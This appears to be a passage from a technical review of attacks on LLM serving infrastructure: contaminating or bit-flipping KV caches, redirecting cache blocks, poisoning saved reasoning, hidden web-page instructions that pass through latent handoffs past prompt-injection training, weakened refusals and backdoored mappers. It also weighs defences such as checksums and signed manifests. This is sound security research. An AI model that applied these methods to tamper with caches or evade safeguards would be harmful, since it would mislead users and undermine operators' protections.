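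They also give little evidence of how often people encounter malicious adapters. Lelle trained every adapter in the study, and the other detection studies also used backdoors that researchers made for testing. Liu and colleagues present their examples of malicious adapters as hypothetical. Hsu and colleagues mention several real-world cases but do not describe them, so none of these studies documents a case of a malicious adapter harming its users. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, point out that no recognised body vets adapters, which would make malicious ones hard to count.

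## Can an attacker alter or contaminate cached states?

A malicious adapter works only if somebody installs it, whereas serving software saves and reloads KV caches automatically, and users rarely know when it does.

Someone who can write to the memory or storage that holds a cache can alter the stored numbers directly. An ordinary customer can't, but may be able to contaminate the cache by sending a request whose states the server later reuses for another customer. Contaminated states are stored exactly as the model computed them, but they come from text that the other customer never sent.

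### Overwriting part of a cache

Ganesh and colleagues tested an attack that alters cached states, which they call History Swapping. Their attacker can read and write cached keys and values, either in storage or as they move between pieces of hardware, but can't change the prompt or the weights. The user asks for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, the researchers overwrite the most recent part of the cache with states that the same model computed while explaining the life cycle of a star.

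The researchers made 324 runs on four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, varying the time of the overwrite, its size, the layers it covered and the length of the answer. The topic changed in 64 runs, all of which overwrote every layer. The list of settings implies that 108 runs did so, which means the attack worked in about 59% of them. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that overwriting the later layers redirects the text. Model size made little difference, with 14 to 18 changes of topic per model.

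The attacker had only loose control over the model's output. Three runs on the 8-billion-parameter model differed only in how much of the cache the researchers replaced. When they replaced a quarter, the model kept writing about coffee for some time before it switched to stars. When they replaced half, it repeated "1000" until it reached the length limit. When they replaced three-quarters, it started on stars immediately but ended with a table of coffee variables. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model had planned the table early in its answer, and that this plan survived in the part of the cache they hadn't replaced.

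The experiment used a single pair of harmless topics, and both prompts asked for an explanation. The swapped cache therefore changed the topic of the model's answer but not the task. The runs don't show whether a swapped cache could make the model translate text, call a tool or drop a safeguard.

Cruder changes mostly damage the output. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) added noise to cached keys, set them to zero or rotated them in three older models. Strong changes lowered the score on one reading-comprehension test from 77.4 to 7.2. An attacker with write access can easily ruin an answer, but Ganesh and colleagues needed a coherent block of states from the same model to choose the answer's topic.

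### Changing a single bit

An attacker without write access might change a cache through a hardware fault. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that the disturbance flips a bit in a neighbouring row, which the program may not have permission to write to. Researchers have demonstrated this on ordinary computer memory and on some graphics cards.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, examined what such a bit flip would do to vLLM. The software stores its cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. When many requests begin with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), vLLM keeps one copy of its blocks for all of them. It does not check whether the stored numbers have changed.

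The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. Most current systems store each cached number in 16 bits, in a format called BF16:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/128)

Here s is the sign bit, e is the eight-bit exponent and m is the seven-bit fraction. For the number 0.75, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 64. Flipping the lowest bit of m gives about 0.754, flipping its highest bit gives 0.5, and flipping s gives −0.75. Flipping the highest bit of e gives about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which dominates the rest of the calculation.

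Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated 2,400 bit flips in the cached values of Qwen3-8B, spread evenly over the 16 bit positions. At 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of the flips made the output collapse into repetition or nonsense. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused 127 of the 176 collapses. Another 325 flips had no effect, and the other 1,899 changed some or all of the answers but left them fluent. In one case, the model gave "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" as examples instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium".

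A flip affected only requests that began with the same system prompt, so an operator monitoring the whole service might notice little wrong. When the researchers sent 100 further requests after each of 240 flips, the rate of altered answers did not decline.

The researchers did not carry out an attack from start to finish. Their simulation assumes that the attacker can flip a bit at any chosen position, but real Rowhammer flips occur only in certain cells and often in only one direction.

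### How many of the changed answers are wrong?

A changed answer may still be correct. In November 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up that measured the harm, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They flipped bits that leave the text fluent and looked only at questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly before. These are the results for the highest bit of the fraction:

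| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

Short trivia answers seldom changed in wording, but when they did, the meaning usually changed too. Most of the changed programs and chains of reasoning took a different route to the same result. The 59% is probably too high, because the scoring rejected some acceptable rewordings. The researchers read the answers themselves and put it at 47%. Some of the harm in the reasoning task might also have occurred without any flip, since grouping the requests differently for processing was enough to make 1.5% of those answers wrong.

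Almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model already answered wrongly in at least one of 16 attempts without a flip. These questions made up 11% of the trivia test and accounted for all of the harm in it. The attacker therefore can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers will be. In another test, where the system prompt forbade medical advice, 11 of 30 flips led the model to refuse as instructed and then make a medical claim, but this happened on only two of the 100 requests.

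Neither the follow-up nor any other work has physically flipped a bit in a chosen long-lived shared cache block. Researchers have shown that an attacker can detect whether a shared prompt is in the cache, and have flipped some of the relevant bits in graphics memory. An earlier attack, CacheTrap, reached only the short-lived cache of a single request. The most exposed cards are the RTX A6000 and A4000, which some cloud providers rent out with error correction switched off. With error correction on, tests on an A6000 produced 94 detectable errors for one silent error. No one has shown Rowhammer flips on graphics processors with high-bandwidth memory.

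### Redirecting a request to another cache

*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues), the other follow-up from November 2026, changes the record of where cached states are stored and leaves the states themselves intact. For each request, vLLM keeps a row in a *block table* that lists the numbers of the blocks holding that request's cache. Changing one bit can turn block 12 (1100 in binary) into block 13 (1101). The model then reads the keys and values in block 13, even if they belong to another customer.

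If the fault hits the attacker's own row, the attacker's answer can reveal the victim's text. In one demonstration, a user who asked about flu received advice about another user's lung cancer. If the fault hits the victim's row, the attacker's text influences the victim's answer. The model normally told a simulated patient who described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats to seek care immediately. After the redirection, it discussed acid reflux and muscle strain, because it had read the attacker's description of mild pain after food and stress.

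This gives an attacker more influence than flipping a bit in the cached numbers, because the attacker writes the text behind the substituted states. Wang and colleagues simulated the fault in 248 medical scenarios with seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while appearing to fit the patient's question. Other language models made these judgements, and their ratings differed considerably. For the same set of altered answers, one rated 54% as fitting the question and another rated 92% as fitting. The model's task also stayed the same, because both users had asked for medical advice.

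Wang and colleagues then used Rowhammer to produce the fault physically on a desktop computer, which ran vLLM and a small Llama model on its ordinary processor and memory. They allowed 90 minutes per attempt, and succeeded in three of ten attempts to read the victim's context and eight of ten attempts to alter the victim's answer.

The researchers gave themselves two advantages that an attacker would lack. They used a module with control over the operating system to move the block table onto memory cells known to flip, and they paused the serving engine during each attack. When they tried to move the table without the module, it landed in the right place in 36 of 302 attempts. They did not attempt the physical attack on a graphics processor. An attacker can predict a particular victim's block only while the server still has blocks it has never used. After that, a fault would reach an arbitrary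 customer's cache or do nothing useful.

vLLM's maintainers reacted differently to the two flaws. In April 2026 they declined a patch from Yamamoto and Matsuura because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. In September they confirmed the block-table flaw as a vulnerability, and they have since proposed a fix.

### One paragraph with two cached states

An attacker can contaminate cached states without access to the memory that holds them. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions with the help of an FAQ, one paragraph of which says "Visitors may park in Lot B until 6 pm." This paragraph follows a note that Lot B is closed for repairs in one employee's request, and only a greeting in another's. The paragraph's cached states differ between the two requests because the text before it differs, even though its own wording is the same.

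Like the keys and values of "France" in the earlier example, those of "B" depend on the preceding words from the second layer up. Imagine that each value in the first layer is a single number and that "B" gives 80% of its attention to the paragraph, with an average value of 5, and 20% to whatever precedes it. If the greeting has the value 0 and the repair note the value 10, attention produces

after the greeting: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

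after the repair note: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6

The second layer computes its key and value for "B" from an activation that includes the 4 or the 6. When the FAQ paragraph follows the repair note, its cache contains a trace of the closure, which the paragraph itself doesn't mention.

*Prefix caching* keeps these two versions apart. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, vLLM files each block under a hash computed from three things:

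hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokensᵢ, extrasᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous block's hash, tokensᵢ are the current block's tokens, and extrasᵢ identify things like the adapter in use. Each hash is computed from the previous one, so the hash of the FAQ paragraph depends on all the text before it. The request with the greeting therefore produces a different hash from the one with the repair note, and the server finds no match and recomputes the paragraph's states. It would reuse the states from the repair note request only for a request that contains the same note, where anyone reading the prompt could see it.

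The disadvantage is that harmless differences also prevent reuse. An assistant that looks up documents may place the same FAQ after different material every time, so the server must process it again for each request. *Position-independent reuse* avoids this by looking up a passage by its own tokens alone. The server can then reuse states computed when the passage followed different text, including the repair note. As a result, the assistant could tell the second employee that Lot B is closed, although that information isn't in the request.

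Engineers already knew that reused states fit their new context badly, but they treated this as an accuracy problem. Some systems, such as CacheBlend, recompute the states of selected tokens in the new context. Zhang and colleagues tested reuse, without any attack, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% correctly with no reuse, 58% when it reused the states unchanged, and 68% when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of them.

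### HijackKV

Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce such a mismatch deliberately. The attacker, an ordinary customer, sends a request that puts specially constructed text before a passage other people are likely to use. The server stores the states of that passage. When a victim later sends the passage with a question, the server loads the attacker's version of the states, even though the victim's request doesn't contain the constructed text. The attacker must know that the server reuses states this way across customers. In the main tests, the attacker also has a private copy of the same model.

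The tests covered three models of about 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The 94% success rate in the paper's summary matches the average untargeted rate. The targeted rate, for answers the attacker had chosen, averaged about 90%. Rewording the victim's questions made little difference.

The rates depend on favourable conditions, however. Contaminated states supplied 30% of the victim's context in the main tests. When they supplied 10%, the targeted rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell to between 53% and 81%, depending on how the system recomputed states. The rate was 47% when 2,048 tokens of unrelated conversation separated the contaminated passage from the question. An ordinary misleading passage used in place of the constructed text succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

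An attacker without a copy of the target model has much less control over its answers. Zhang and colleagues prepared text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against other models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the text produced the attacker's chosen answer about 37% of the time (the targeted rate) and disrupted the model's answer about 75% of the time (the untargeted rate). On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the targeted rate was only about 11%, though the untargeted rate was about 88%.

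In all these question-answering tests, the model still tried to answer the victim's question. The attacker supplied a false answer and did not give the model another task. The reported success rate in a separate programming test was 95.5%, but the attacker's only aim was to make the model begin with nonsense and spoil the rest of its code.

### Reasoning saved for later questions

Some experimental systems save cached states to improve later answers as well as to save time. After a model works through a problem, the system stores the states of its response and loads them for similar questions. It may discard earlier reasoning steps to save space, but their influence can remain in the stored states, which the model computed while those steps were still in its context.

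Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, exploited this with less access than the main HijackKV tests assume. Their attacker uses only the chat interface, sees only text and needs no copy of the model. The attacker must be able to save responses to a store that other users share. An attack on a multiple-choice question succeeds if the model picks an option chosen in advance. In programming, the code must run and do something specific that departs from the intended solution. Each cell gives the success rate when the later query was the same, followed by the rate for a different query in the same group:

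| Task | Gemma-2-9B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 73% / 24% | 79% / 22% | 46% / 20% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 57% / 44% | 71% / 46% | 40% / 37% |
| Longer programs (BigCodeBench) | 61% / 28% | 77% / 16% | 67% / 22% |

The second figures in the science row are weak evidence, because these questions have four options and random guessing would reach about 25%. The programming figures are better evidence, since a program is unlikely to show the attacker's chosen behaviour by chance. The programming attack is also closer to latent task injection than a wrong answer is, because the model writes working code that does something the user did not request.

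To find out whether the discarded reasoning mattered, Zhu and colleagues compared the stored states with states computed from the same saved response on its own. The stored states succeeded more often for every model and task. The saved response was not entirely innocent, though, as it also contained the attacker's answer. (A detector that read these responses flagged 1% of them.)

The tests with different queries probably overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers built the shared store in advance from contaminated entries, so these did not have to compete with uncontaminated ones. They tested separately whether an attacker could produce suitable entries by chatting with the model. With 30 questions and three attempts at each, the model gave satisfactory responses within 20 calls in 94% of cases.

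Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on the same models and tasks with a limited computing budget, and it succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time when the query was the same. HijackKV's 94% average is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on other tasks or for attackers with fewer resources.

### Which deployed systems are exposed?

An attack like HijackKV can contaminate a cache only if the server reuses a passage's cached states when the preceding text differs, shares those states between customers, and stores states from customers' own requests. By default, vLLM shares its prefix cache between all tenants, but it reuses a block only when the preceding text is identical. According to OpenAI's documentation, its cache also requires prompts to begin identically. Neither cache allows the attack if the matching works as intended.

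Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial platform that already offers position-independent reuse. They ran all their experiments on their own machines and told the founders of a company selling such technology about their findings. A platform that supports this kind of reuse isn't automatically vulnerable, because an operator may enable it for only one organisation, and the attack would then have to come from inside.

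Many document retrieval systems avoid the problem because they compute each document's states separately, before any customer sends a request, so no customer's text precedes the document. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack applies less to these systems, and consider it most relevant to services that cache passages during live conversations or while an agent works.

Even on an exposed server, the attacker has to store a passage before someone else does. A popular passage probably has honest states in the cache already, and few people will reuse an obscure one. The best targets are in between, such as a document or code file that several teams use occasionally. An attacker can guess from response times whether a passage is in the cache. In a preliminary test, guesses based on one query were right 81.4% of the time, but the query may store the honest version and spoil the attack.

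Attacks through saved reasoning currently have a narrower reach. Zhu and colleagues tested a research system called log-augmented generation, in which users can add to a shared store. A service that keeps each user's saved reasoning private would not let one user contaminate another's.

An attacker needs access to the machines to alter cached states directly. An intruder who could modify the unencrypted cache transfers between vLLM servers, or the disk caches filed under a hash of their text, could use either for History Swapping. Isolating the network and restricting access to the storage removes most of that opportunity, but an insider would still have it.

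### What each defence leaves open

Exact prefix matching is the simplest protection against contamination, but it gives up the extra reuse that position-independent systems were built to provide. It also depends on a hash that an attacker can't reproduce with a different prompt. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* describes a failure of this kind in vLLM, which used Python's built-in hash function. Python 3.12 made the hash of an empty value predictable, so someone who knew which prompts were in use could more easily construct a different prompt with the same hash. The server would then reuse states computed from the wrong text. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) lists versions before 0.7.2 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* recommends a hash with stronger collision resistance, such as SHA-256. Prefix matching doesn't protect against someone who alters the cached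 states after the server has stored them.

Separating tenants limits who can contaminate whose cache. In vLLM, an operator can add a *cache salt*, an extra value that enters the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share states. Users who share a salt remain exposed to each other. The salt also doesn't prevent redirection, because the fault changes the block table after the server has looked up the hash. Wang and colleagues recommend giving tenants who don't trust each other separate serving instances, each with its own pool of blocks, so that a changed table entry can't lead to another tenant's cache. The operator then loses the efficiency of processing different tenants' requests together, and an insider with access to one instance can still alter its cache.

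A server can detect changes to the cached numbers with a *checksum*. Yamamoto and Matsuura added one to vLLM that computes a SHA-256 hash of a block's keys and values when the server stores them, then checks them against that hash before each request uses them. If they don't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 unaltered requests. It caused no measurable slowdown, with generation running at 13.8 tokens per second with the check and 13.7 without it. That test processed one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics unit share memory. With a separate graphics card, the server would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block for each check.

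The checksum misses a flip that occurs after the check but before the model reads the block. An intruder who can replace both the block and its stored checksum would also defeat it. More importantly, the checksum can't detect contamination. In the parking example, the states computed after the repair note haven't changed since the server stored them, so their checksum matches. The checksum also matches when a redirected request reads an intact block that belongs to someone else.

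To prevent redirection, a server has to check the block table. The patches from vLLM and Sonar, a related serving engine, keep a separate record of which blocks the server assigned to each request and reject any entry that doesn't match it. Wang and colleagues reviewed both patches and found that, in their tests, the patches stopped the altered entries but slowed the server somewhat. The patches don't check the contents of the blocks, so a server still needs a checksum as well.

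Recomputation is the only one of these defences that acts on contaminated states after a server has accepted them for reuse. The server processes part of the reused passage again in its new context, which replaces some of the attacker's influence. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which tokens to recompute. One combines the rules of CacheBlend and a similar system called EPIC, and the other picks the tokens that receive most attention from the user's question. Costs are relative to the first method at 20%:

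| Share recomputed | Targeted success, combined rules | Cost | Targeted success, most-attended tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

Existing systems usually recompute 10 to 20%, which restores most of the lost accuracy but leaves the attack working about half the time or more. At 80%, more than one attack in ten still succeeds, and most of the saving from reuse is gone. An attacker who expects recomputation can also prepare for it. In one set of tests, this raised success by as much as 19%, even when the attacker guessed the server's method wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a server refuse to reuse a passage if the recomputed states differ too much from the stored ones. The threshold would be hard to set because untampered states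 also differ when the text before them changes.

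## What happens when models pass internal states to one another?

Serving software normally loads a cache back into the model that computed it. Some experimental systems also use caches as messages between models. In a *latent handoff*, one model reads a document and passes its keys and values to another model, which continues from them without reading the document itself.

Latent handoffs appeal to developers of multi-agent systems, in which several language models, or *agents*, each handle part of a task. Agents usually exchange text, which is slow because the sender writes it token by token and the receiver must then process every token. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) mentions a six-hour programming session in which eight agents exchanged 2,482 messages, and cites Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single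 agent on comparable tasks. Text can also lose information. An agent that writes "Lot B is the best choice" leaves out the options it rejected, but its cache may still contain traces of them.

### How much a handoff helps

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero compared sending caches with sending text between agents, using questions that no agent could answer alone. Each specialist agent received some of the facts, then sent either a short written statement or its whole cache to a coordinator, which gave the answer. All the agents were copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

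On 65 questions, the coordinator's answer was exactly right 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% of the time with text. That difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval, −1.5 to 23.1 percentage points, includes zero. A larger test on 7,405 HotPotQA questions is more convincing, with caches raising the score from 24.4% to 45.0%, and from 37.8% to 52.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

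In the smaller test, the estimated time per question fell from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds, assuming the specialists work in parallel, but the system had to move about 279 megabytes of cache per question. The comparison also favours caches, because a specialist's cache covers every fact in its prompt, while the written statement is short. Longer messages might have narrowed the gap.

### Mappers between different models

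According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of the same model can share caches directly, but a cache generally has to be converted before a different model can use it. The two models may have different numbers of layers, and even when the shapes match, the same values can represent different things in each model. A *mapper* is software that converts one model's cache into an approximation of the cache another model would have computed from the same text.

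Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built a simple mapper at NVIDIA for models of different sizes from the same family. It predicts each of the receiving model's keys as

k̂ = xW + b

Here x contains the sender's keys for the same token, taken from several layers and joined end to end. The researchers ran both models on 500 passages of text and chose the matrix W and constant b that bring k̂ closest to the receiver's own keys. The values have their own W and b. These models also rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the mapper removes the sender's rotation first and applies the receiver's at the end.

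When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the sender and the 32-billion-parameter model was the receiver, a single layer of the sender predicted 56% of the variation in the receiver's keys and 32% of the variation in its values. Using several layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. With the mapped cache, the larger model kept 98% of its usual accuracy across five tests. Three other pairs of models kept 73 to 88%, and two kept only 42 to 44%. Some losses on individual tests were much larger than the averages. One Llama pair, for example, kept 73% overall but only 18% on school maths problems.

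Converting a cache was 2.7 to 25 times faster than having the receiver process the text. Baser and colleagues later traced the worst result, for a pair of Ministral models, to an error in handling the rotation. After they fixed it, the larger Ministral model scored 68.4% on a broad knowledge test with the mapped cache, compared with 72.2% when it read the text itself.

### Making a group of agents fail

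An attacker who can change a cache between two agents may be able to spoil the final answer without changing any message. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, with four agents that plan, criticise, refine and judge an answer. Their attacker can read saved internal states and change a cache before the next agent uses it, but can't change the prompts, the weights or the last agent. Someone with access to the infrastructure could be in this position, as could a supplier whose software passes the caches between agents.

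These are the lowest accuracies they report in their main experiments after adding vectors from runs on hostile text to the handoffs in clean runs:

| Test | No attack | Vector computed without training | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.0% | 37.2% | 2.7% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 91.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 60.4% | 38.4% | 0.0% |

Each result comes from a search over layers and strengths for the most damaging setting that still produced valid answers. Typical settings did much less damage. With one kind of untrained vector, accuracy on school maths fell to 43% at the most damaging setting, but the median across valid settings was 81%.

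As a comparison for the extracted vectors, Wang and colleagues also added random vectors of the same strength at the same places. Accuracy was 43 to 50% with the extracted vectors and 72 to 90% with the random ones. Vectors made from ordinary differences between harmless runs left accuracy at 88% or higher. The direction of the change therefore mattered. This comparison does not cover the trained vectors, which had the largest effects.

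All these figures measure failure, not success at a task the attacker chose. In one problem about a calorie limit, the undisturbed system allowed part servings and answered 48 grams. After the attack, it assumed servings had to be whole and answered 0 grams. The 0% on science questions is harder to interpret. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests the vector consistently pushed the system away from the right option. The scoring program may also have been unable to read some answers, since the researchers found high rates of invalid output alongside a few of the most extreme drops.

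Brito and Baquero came closer to controlling the result. They told one specialist to support a particular wrong answer, and the coordinator gave that answer to 27 of the 65 questions. It would probably have given some of those answers without the attack, because the system already missed about two-thirds of the questions. The attacker chose an answer, but the coordinator was still working on the user's task.

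### Filters that look for unusual caches

A receiver could try to reject caches that look abnormal. Wang and colleagues tested this against an attacker that did not try to avoid detection, comparing the size of the states in each layer with their size in clean runs. For one kind of vector, the check detected 85% of the weakest changes to both keys and values and 94% of changes twice as strong, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

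Brito and Baquero tested a similar filter, which rejects a specialist whose keys are much larger than its peers'. It caught all 65 caches in which they replaced part of the contents with random numbers and all 65 in which they multiplied part by eight. It rejected no honest specialist.

The filter then failed against an attacker who kept the keys at their normal size. It caught none of the 65 altered caches, and the share of exactly right answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the score fell from 47% to 16%, and the filter again caught nothing. A filter trained to recognise altered caches also caught none of the 65 once the attacker took it into account, and the system scored slightly lower with it (9.2%) than when it discarded specialists at random (10.8%).

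The attacker needs the coordinator's weights and must compute a separate change for each question. Reusing a change prepared for a different question did much less damage. A more basic problem for filters is that an honest specialist's cache may look unusual because it contains facts the others never saw.

### When one model reads a page and another acts on it

The attacks described so far require access to the cache or control of an agent. Baser and colleagues found one that requires only the ability to write a web page.

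Suppose an assistant uses a large, carefully trained model for its main work and a cheaper model to read web pages. The cheaper model reads a page and passes its cache through a mapper to the main model, which answers the user without processing the page's text. If someone has hidden an instruction in the page, only the cheaper model reads it as text.

The main model in the experiment was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained to ignore instructions inside untrusted data. The model that read the data was a 3-billion-parameter Llama without this training. In a test based on a dataset called AlpacaFarm, the researchers added an instruction to print a fixed word to 208 pieces of data, in eight variations. A second test, TaskTracker, used 3,000 questions about paragraphs that also contained unrelated tasks, such as requests for computer code. The table gives the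 share of planted instructions that the answering model followed:

| Model that read the data | Model that answered | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 3B Llama, with NVIDIA's simple mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| 3B Llama, with a trained mapper fitted to chats | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary 8B Llama 3.1, no mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
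| Ordinary 8B Llama 3.1 | Ordinary 8B Llama 3.1 | 34.7% | 24.8% |

Meta-SecAlign-8B is a retrained copy of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, so it can use that model's cache without conversion. Mapping errors therefore can't have caused the 31.9% in the row without a mapper. The model also performed as well as usual on general tests when it used this cache, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the result either.

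The training had mainly changed how the model computes keys and values for untrusted data. When Meta-SecAlign-8B reads a page, the states it computes evidently mark the hidden instruction as something to ignore. The ordinary Llama had no such training, so its cache represented the same words as an instruction to follow. Meta-SecAlign-8B answered from that cache, so it missed the step that provides most of its protection. The rest of its protection lowered the rate by only about three percentage points, from 34.7% to 31.9%.

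This attack starts as ordinary prompt injection but reaches the main model as latent task injection. A log of the whole system would still show the instruction on the page, and a filter that checked the page before the cheaper model read it might catch the instruction. But the main model's protective training applied to text, and the instruction did not reach that model as text.

With one of the eight mappers, only 1.9% of the planted instructions in AlpacaFarm succeeded, but this apparent exception was a breakdown rather than a working defence. Baser and colleagues found that the model was refusing the whole request in about half or more of the cases they examined. They fitted all the mappers for ordinary Llama. One fitted for Meta-SecAlign-8B might preserve more of that model's training, though the result without a mapper suggests that this would not be enough. Nobody has tested a system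 in which the main model processes the user's instruction itself and receives only the untrusted data as a mapped cache.

### Refusals across a handoff

Handoffs can also weaken a model's refusals. Baser and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests through 24 combinations of model family, mapper and fitting data, using only legitimate components. The attack success rate rose significantly in 13 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points, but fell in four of the eight Llama combinations.

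The effect was more consistent when the sender was a public copy of the smaller model with its refusals removed: the success rate rose in all 24 combinations, by 16 to 45 points, although neither the mapper nor the receiving model had changed. The cache apparently carried the sender's tendency to comply. In one Qwen combination, the larger model still scored 69% on a broad knowledge test, so an operator who checked only its abilities would have noticed little.

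A mapper can contain a backdoor too. The researchers added poisoned examples to the data used to fit a Qwen mapper, and harmful requests with the trigger then succeeded 38 to 49% of the time, compared with 21% through a clean mapper. Without the trigger, harmful requests succeeded about 13% of the time through the poisoned mapper and about 22% through the clean one, so an operator who compared the two without knowing the trigger would have picked the poisoned one.

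Repeated handoffs mostly corrupt the internal state, since each mapper works on the errors of the one before. After six handoffs on harmless requests, accuracy on school maths had fallen by 28 to 92 points in every combination. In one case, three handoffs reduced it from 91% to 8%, while the score on a multiple-choice test stayed at 71% because that test scores only a single token.

### A guard at the receiving end

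Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a defence that adds a small trained correction to the mapped keys and values before the receiving model uses them. They trained it to make that model answer as it would have if it had processed the text itself. On long prompts, the guard takes 4 to 8% of the time the model would need to process the text, so it preserves most of the time saved by the handoff.

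The guard works well against the unsafe sender it was trained on. In the Qwen pair, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 23%, close to the 19% measured when the larger model read the requests itself. The rates for the Llama and Ministral pairs also returned to about their normal levels.

It is less satisfactory against planted instructions. The standard version reduced the share that succeeded from 29.6% to 10.0%, and a stricter version reduced it to zero, but both did so largely by refusing to answer. The standard version refused 24% of inputs that contained a planted instruction and no clean inputs. The stricter version refused 94% of inputs with a planted instruction and 18% of clean ones. With the stricter version, someone who plants an instruction in a web page could no longer redirect the assistant, but could often stop it from answering.

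The guard also fails against an attacker who knows its weights. When the researchers retrained the unsafe sender to get past the stricter guard, harmful requests succeeded 73 to 88% of the time. The same training without access to the guard left the rate at about 10% in the two pairs they tested. Operators would have to keep the guard's weights secret, and Baser and colleagues say the guard cannot replace checking where a cache came from.

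### Signed manifests

Brito and Baquero's defence checks a cache's origin. The sender attaches a *manifest*, a short record that names the specialist, the session and the model, describes the shape of the cache, and includes hashes of the written statement and of the cache itself. The sender then computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(key, manifest)

HMAC is a standard function whose output, the tag, nobody can predict without the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and the hashes and rejects the cache if anything differs. Someone who alters the cache in transit changes its hash but cannot produce a matching tag.

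In tests, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the original experiments had not saved the full caches and the researchers had to replay recorded identities and descriptions instead. They showed separately, on small examples, that the check detects a change to a single number. The check's main strength is the mathematics of the hash, which doesn't depend on how the attacker alters the cache, and this is why it succeeds where the anomaly filters failed.

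The system also needs a rule for what to do after it rejects a cache. When the coordinator dropped the rejected cache and used the others, it answered 33.8% of the 65 questions exactly right, the same share as in the undisturbed system.

A manifest proves which model sent a cache, but not that the receiver can safely act on it. A compromised agent that holds the key can compute a harmful cache and sign it correctly. The check would also accept the caches in the web-page experiment, where the cheaper model was not compromised and nobody altered its cache afterwards.

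### The KVMark watermark

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, propose putting the proof of origin inside the cache. The sender adds a faint pattern to some of the keys and values:

v′ = v + ασ

Here v is the original number, α is a small constant, and σ is +1 or −1 in an order determined by a secret key. Suppose four cached numbers are 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, α is 0.03, and the signs are +, −, + and −. The marked numbers are 0.53, 0.27, −0.37 and −0.23. A receiver who knows the signs multiplies each marked number by its sign and takes the average. The original numbers cancel, leaving 0.03. In a real cache they cancel only approximately, but averaging over thousands of them keeps the remainder small.

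The receiver uses a key to score the cache's watermark and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01. Across 1,500 handoffs between copies of a Qwen3 model, unaltered caches scored at least 0.291 with the correct key, and no score with a wrong key exceeded 0.007. The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy in four tests.

Beheshti and Xu's watermark is meant to be fragile, so that harmful tampering breaks it, and under their rule the receiver accepts a cache if it finds the mark. They report 100% detection under attack, which means that the receiver still found the mark and would have accepted the altered caches. One attack reduced the system's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the average watermark score only from 0.307 to 0.302. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because 0.302 is higher than the lowest score of an unaltered cache.

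In the small example, adding 0.2 to all four marked numbers changes the cache considerably, but the additions cancel when the receiver applies the signs, so the average is still 0.03. A check against a manifest would reject that cache because its hash no longer matches.

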